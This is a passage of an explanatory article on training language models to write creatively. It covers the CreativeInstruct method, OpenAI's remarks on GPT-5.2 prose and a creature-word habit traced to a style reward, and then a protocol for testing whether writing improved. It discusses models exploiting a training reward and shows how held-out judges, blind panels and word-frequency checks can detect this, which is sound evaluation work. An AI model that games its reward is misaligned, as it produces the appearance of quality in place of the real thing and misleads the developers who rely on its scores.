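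*CreativeInstruct* (2026) trains a model on example texts instead of a reward, as fine-tuning on authors' books does, so the model has no score to exploit. It creates the texts by switching between a base model and its further-trained version, then uses them to instruction-tune a single model. Human evaluators preferred that model's output for creativity, and measured quality fell only slightly. Their preference is better evidence than a higher score from an automated judge that resembles a training reward.

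### What OpenAI has said about its models' prose

Writing can also get worse while a developer is optimising something else. At a town hall for developers in January 2026, someone raised users' complaints that GPT-5.2's writing was "unwieldy". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied, "I think we just screwed that up" (Futurism, *Regression to Mean*). He explained that the company had put coding and reasoning first (Search Engine Journal, *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*).

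The admission is believable because it was embarrassing for the company, but it doesn't show which part of the training changed the prose. Altman hoped that later versions of GPT-5 would be "much better" at writing than GPT-4.5. No OpenAI model was in the top 15 of Arena's creative-writing ranking in November 2026, but that ranking reflects voters' tastes and doesn't settle whether they were.

OpenAI traced its model's overuse of goblins to a reward for style. It first investigated after users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed the goblins asked the company to check for them. No evaluation score had dropped. The investigation found that the model also mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons too often, so a filter for "goblin" alone would have missed much of the habit.

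OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and employees who tested it noticed the same habit. The company had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the habit. It outlasted the personality that the reward was meant to shape, which is a good reason to look for such side effects before releasing a model.

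### Testing whether the writing improved

An evaluator should decide before training begins which prompts and judges to keep out of it. A held-out judge should come from a different model family and shouldn't have been trained on the same preference data as the reward model. The evaluator saves copies of the model at regular intervals and uses the judge to score their responses to the held-out prompts. If the training reward keeps rising after these scores level off or fall, the model has probably started to exploit the reward.

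Using the held-out judge to choose the best copy makes it part of the optimisation, and its score for that copy will tend to be a little too high. The final assessment therefore needs a blind panel of experts who supplied none of the edits or preferences used in training. At least some of the panel should have a different background from the people who supplied that data.

The panel compares the starting model with the chosen copy on new prompts, using outputs of matched length. The evaluator needs about 200 pairs, each from a different prompt, to have a good chance of detecting a true preference of 60%, and nearly 800 to detect one of 55%. A copy from earlier in training is also worth including, because an over-trained model can still beat the starting model.

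To measure diversity, the evaluator has the starting model and the chosen copy each write ten answers to each of a few prompts and one answer to each of several hundred others. Readers label the ideas in the repeated answers to see whether the model now gives the same response more often. In the larger set, the evaluator can use the log-likelihood formula for overused words to find words that became much more common during training, which would easily have identified "galactic". Raters can then compare sets of ten texts on different subjects to see whether the new habits bother them.

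The human baseline consists of texts that people write for the same prompts, at the same length and without access to a model. The experts judge these alongside the machine texts, without knowing which is which. This baseline is needed because a model that beats its predecessor 60% of the time might have improved only from poor to mediocre. The human texts also help show whether a loss of variety matters, since it may do no harm if the starting model's answers varied more than people's.

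If the experts see no improvement, the developer should keep the earlier model, however much the reward has risen. The choice is harder when the new model's individual texts are better but have become more alike. The new model may suit someone who needs a single speech, but an editor who reads its work every day may prefer the earlier model.
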